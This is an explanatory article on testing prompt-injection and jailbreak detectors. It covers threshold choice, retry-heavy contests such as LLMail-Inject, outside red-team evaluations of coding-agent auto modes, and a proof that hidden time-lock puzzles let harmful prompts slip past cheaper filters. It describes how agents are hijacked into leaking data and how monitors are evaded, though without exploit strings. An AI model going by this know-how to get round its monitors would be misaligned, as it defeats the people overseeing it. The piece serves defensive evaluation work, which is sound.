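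Threshold tuning is a third way evaluations can overstate a detector's performance. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) complain that published evaluations often tune a separate threshold for each dataset. A live service can't do that, because it doesn't know which benchmark an incoming email most resembles.

*Confidently Wrong* measured what happens with a single threshold. For Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, it chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless direct prompts and then kept it for every other test. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The study also measured how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack:

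*S* = (1/|*M*|) Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ),

where *M* is the set of missed attacks and *p*ᵢ is the probability of attack that the detector gave to attack *i*. A value near 1 means that the detector was almost certain the attacks were harmless. *S* was between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout, so a slightly lower threshold would have recovered few of the misses.

Calibration error, a common check on a detector's confidence, would not have revealed this. It measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. On one set of indirect attacks and benign texts, Prompt Guard 2's calibration error was only 0.06 over all the texts but 0.91 over the attacks alone, because the benign texts far outnumbered the attacks.

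### A sounder procedure

An operator can avoid the threshold problem by setting one threshold on its own benign traffic before testing and using it for every result.

The test attacks should come from sources that contributed nothing to training, and near-copies should not be split between training and test. In one check of their own company's detector, Goehausen and Sousa grouped prompts whose short character sequences overlapped by about 80% and kept each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. For attacks people wrote for a contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest splitting by team and by contest phase, since a team often submits many versions of one idea.

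Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for real benign traffic. Judging from their baseline figures, about 73% of the 12,111 samples in Goehausen and Sousa's test must be attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.84. A high F1 on such a mixture is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, as Shire and Kim's results with harmless prompts showed.

Some of the attackers should be people who know how the defence works, can see which attempts failed and have time to try again. The results should include how many attempts they had, because a miss rate per attempt can mislead readers about what a persistent attacker can do.

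Confidence intervals show how much of a result could be luck. Goehausen and Sousa recalculated their scores on 10,000 random resamples of the test data and counted a competitor's result as a tie if it fell inside the interval. If many prompts are variants of the same attack, resampling them individually makes the interval too narrow, so it is better to resample whole groups of variants.

### Attackers with hundreds of attempts

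The LLMail-Inject contest gave attackers this kind of freedom. On its fourth level, they had to make the email assistant send out a figure from someone else's email. The table shows what share of the teams that tried this level against GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded. Spotlighting prevents attacks without detecting them, by marking outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

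| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 32% |
| All of these together | 17% |

The judge flagged 99.4% of the first-phase attacks when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, yet nearly a third of the teams got past it on this level. Repeated attempts explain much of the difference. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of getting through. Contestants also learned from their failures, so their later attempts were probably better. But few real attackers get the free retries and instant feedback that the contestants had.

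When first-phase attacks were replayed, the combined detectors missed 0.2% of them, compared with 0.6% for the judge alone. Combining them also doubled the share of real Enron emails flagged, from 5% to 10%. In the second phase, no submission got past the full set of strengthened defences with GPT-4o-mini as the main model. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so the contest can't show which change was responsible.

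### No successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to evaluate Claude Code's auto mode. The firm used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

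A test with no successes in 720 attempts can't rule out a true success rate of about 0.4% at 95% confidence. If the attempts were independent and each had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%.

But ten repeats of one scenario aren't independent. If an attack fails once, the same attack on the same task will probably fail again. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes.

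| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent attempts | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate the correlation from a test in which every attempt failed, so the limit could lie anywhere in this range. Trajectory Labs would have needed more scenarios, rather than more repeats, to narrow the range. Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks like the ones tested, which had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode.

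The evaluation also provides little evidence of what auto mode's detectors add. With no added safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same Claude models. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the unguarded half of the comparison. At a rate of 0.09%, it would take more than 20,000 unguarded attempts to produce 20 successful attacks for a detector to stop.

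The same scenarios were more informative for OpenAI's Codex, because the model was easier to hijack. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it ran with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox Codex uses with Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

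*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in most of his runs in August 2026. But he ran each version of the attack only five times, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Finding misses, fixing them and testing again

Testers can insert harmful actions into an agent's record themselves to measure a detector separately from a main model that resists attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which this was done with real coding sessions. The inserted failures included data leaks and threats to safety. The pilot also included fixed benchmarks and more interactive attacks. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations and withheld another set.

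Anthropic responded mainly by giving auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on the attacks it had held back. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 hidden attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those and newly miss about 18 of the other 880. That would leave about 78 misses, or 8%. The reported 7% may be slightly lower because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen. A test of only the old misses would have shown the 60 improvements but none of the 18 new failures.

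Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed these attacks to expose weaknesses. Anthropic also didn't report whether the new version blocked more harmless actions, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones more accurately and how much came from blocking more often.

Apollo Research's exercise also raised the question of what counts as a successful detection. A coding agent may write a dangerous change in one step and publish it several steps later. Blocking the first step may interrupt work that would never have caused harm, but waiting leaves the detector fewer chances to act. Apollo Research suggests that developers need to decide where to intervene, and testers have to score the detector by the same rule.

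### The limit on cheaper filters

Repeated testing can improve a detector, but there is a theoretical argument that a filter much cheaper than the main model can't catch everything the model understands. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base it on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A sender can make such a puzzle quickly, but a recipient needs a set amount of computation to open it. The classic version asks for

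*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large primes and *r* is a random number. The sender knows the primes and can use them to shorten the calculation. Anyone else has to square a number *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

In the proof, an innocent-looking prompt hides a harmful request inside a puzzle. The main model has time to solve the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it must let the harmful prompt through almost as often as innocent ones.

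The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see its internals, and that the filter has to accept a large variety of innocent prompts. Most importantly, it shows that *some* language model defeats every such filter. Ball and colleagues construct that model to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), their 2026 version, argues that an outside filter should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough.

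That is a good answer to a company that promises a universal guarantee, but it doesn't predict how many attacks a filter will miss with a particular model. It also matters how much less computing time the filter has than the model. In the usual form of the assumption, the contents of a puzzle that takes *t* steps to open stay hidden from anyone limited to *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. When *t* is large, a filter that uses a tenth of the model's time has far more than *t*^ε steps, so this form of the assumption doesn't show that the filter must fail.

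A related theorem covers filters that read the model's output, even those with more computing power than the model. It applies to outputs whose harm nobody can efficiently recognise in advance. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They agree that output filters are easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. An operator can still block payments to unknown accounts, whatever text persuaded the agent to make them.

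Ball and colleagues conclude that reliable filtering needs resources comparable to the main model's, along with access to its internals. Someone would also have to make sure that such a powerful filter is itself safe. Probes may reduce the resources needed, because they reuse the main model's computations. The theorem about prompts covers only filters without access to those computations, so it leaves open whether a probe would succeed.

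### Keeping the detector current

A detector that passes a good test still gets worse as attacks change. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector weekly, which cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. After the first month, the detector labelled its own training examples, and this worked as well as having people label everything. The method depends on attacks changing gradually. If the detector labels a completely new attack as harmless, it then trains on that mistake. Discarding low-confidence labels may not prevent this, since the detectors in *Confidently Wrong* labelled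 the attacks they missed as harmless with very high confidence. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

Piet and colleagues built a separate search for new kinds of jailbreak. It checks whether a prompt's wording makes a model answer other questions known to be harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed. They recommend using it to bring possible new threats to human analysts rather than to label training data automatically.

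An operator also has to look for misses in its own unflagged traffic. On the hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 tool results a day, a threshold of 0.90 missed ten attacks, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged results on average to find one. A slower detector of a different kind can screen these results first. If it had a false-positive rate of 1%, people would still have to check about 1,000 results for each missed attack, so most operators could do this only for a sample.

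Some of the sample should be random. Reading only the items that scored just below the threshold would take less work, but it would miss attacks that scored near zero. User complaints and cases found by investigators can add attacks that both detectors missed. Confirmed misses can then go into the training data, except for some kept aside for testing.

Each new version of the detector needs another test on old attacks, new attacks and recent benign traffic. The test includes old attacks because a fix can introduce new misses, as it did with auto mode, and benign traffic because a fix can also add false alarms, as Anthropic found when it retrained Fable 5's classifier in June. Apollo Research plans to run its tests periodically and whenever a developer releases a new monitor or the main models become riskier.

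Before switching versions, the operator can run the new detector beside the old one without letting it block anything. Suppose each version flags 500 of a million items, and 400 of the flagged items are the same. Reviewers then need to read only the 200 items that just one version flagged to see whether the flags the new version added or dropped were attacks or false alarms.
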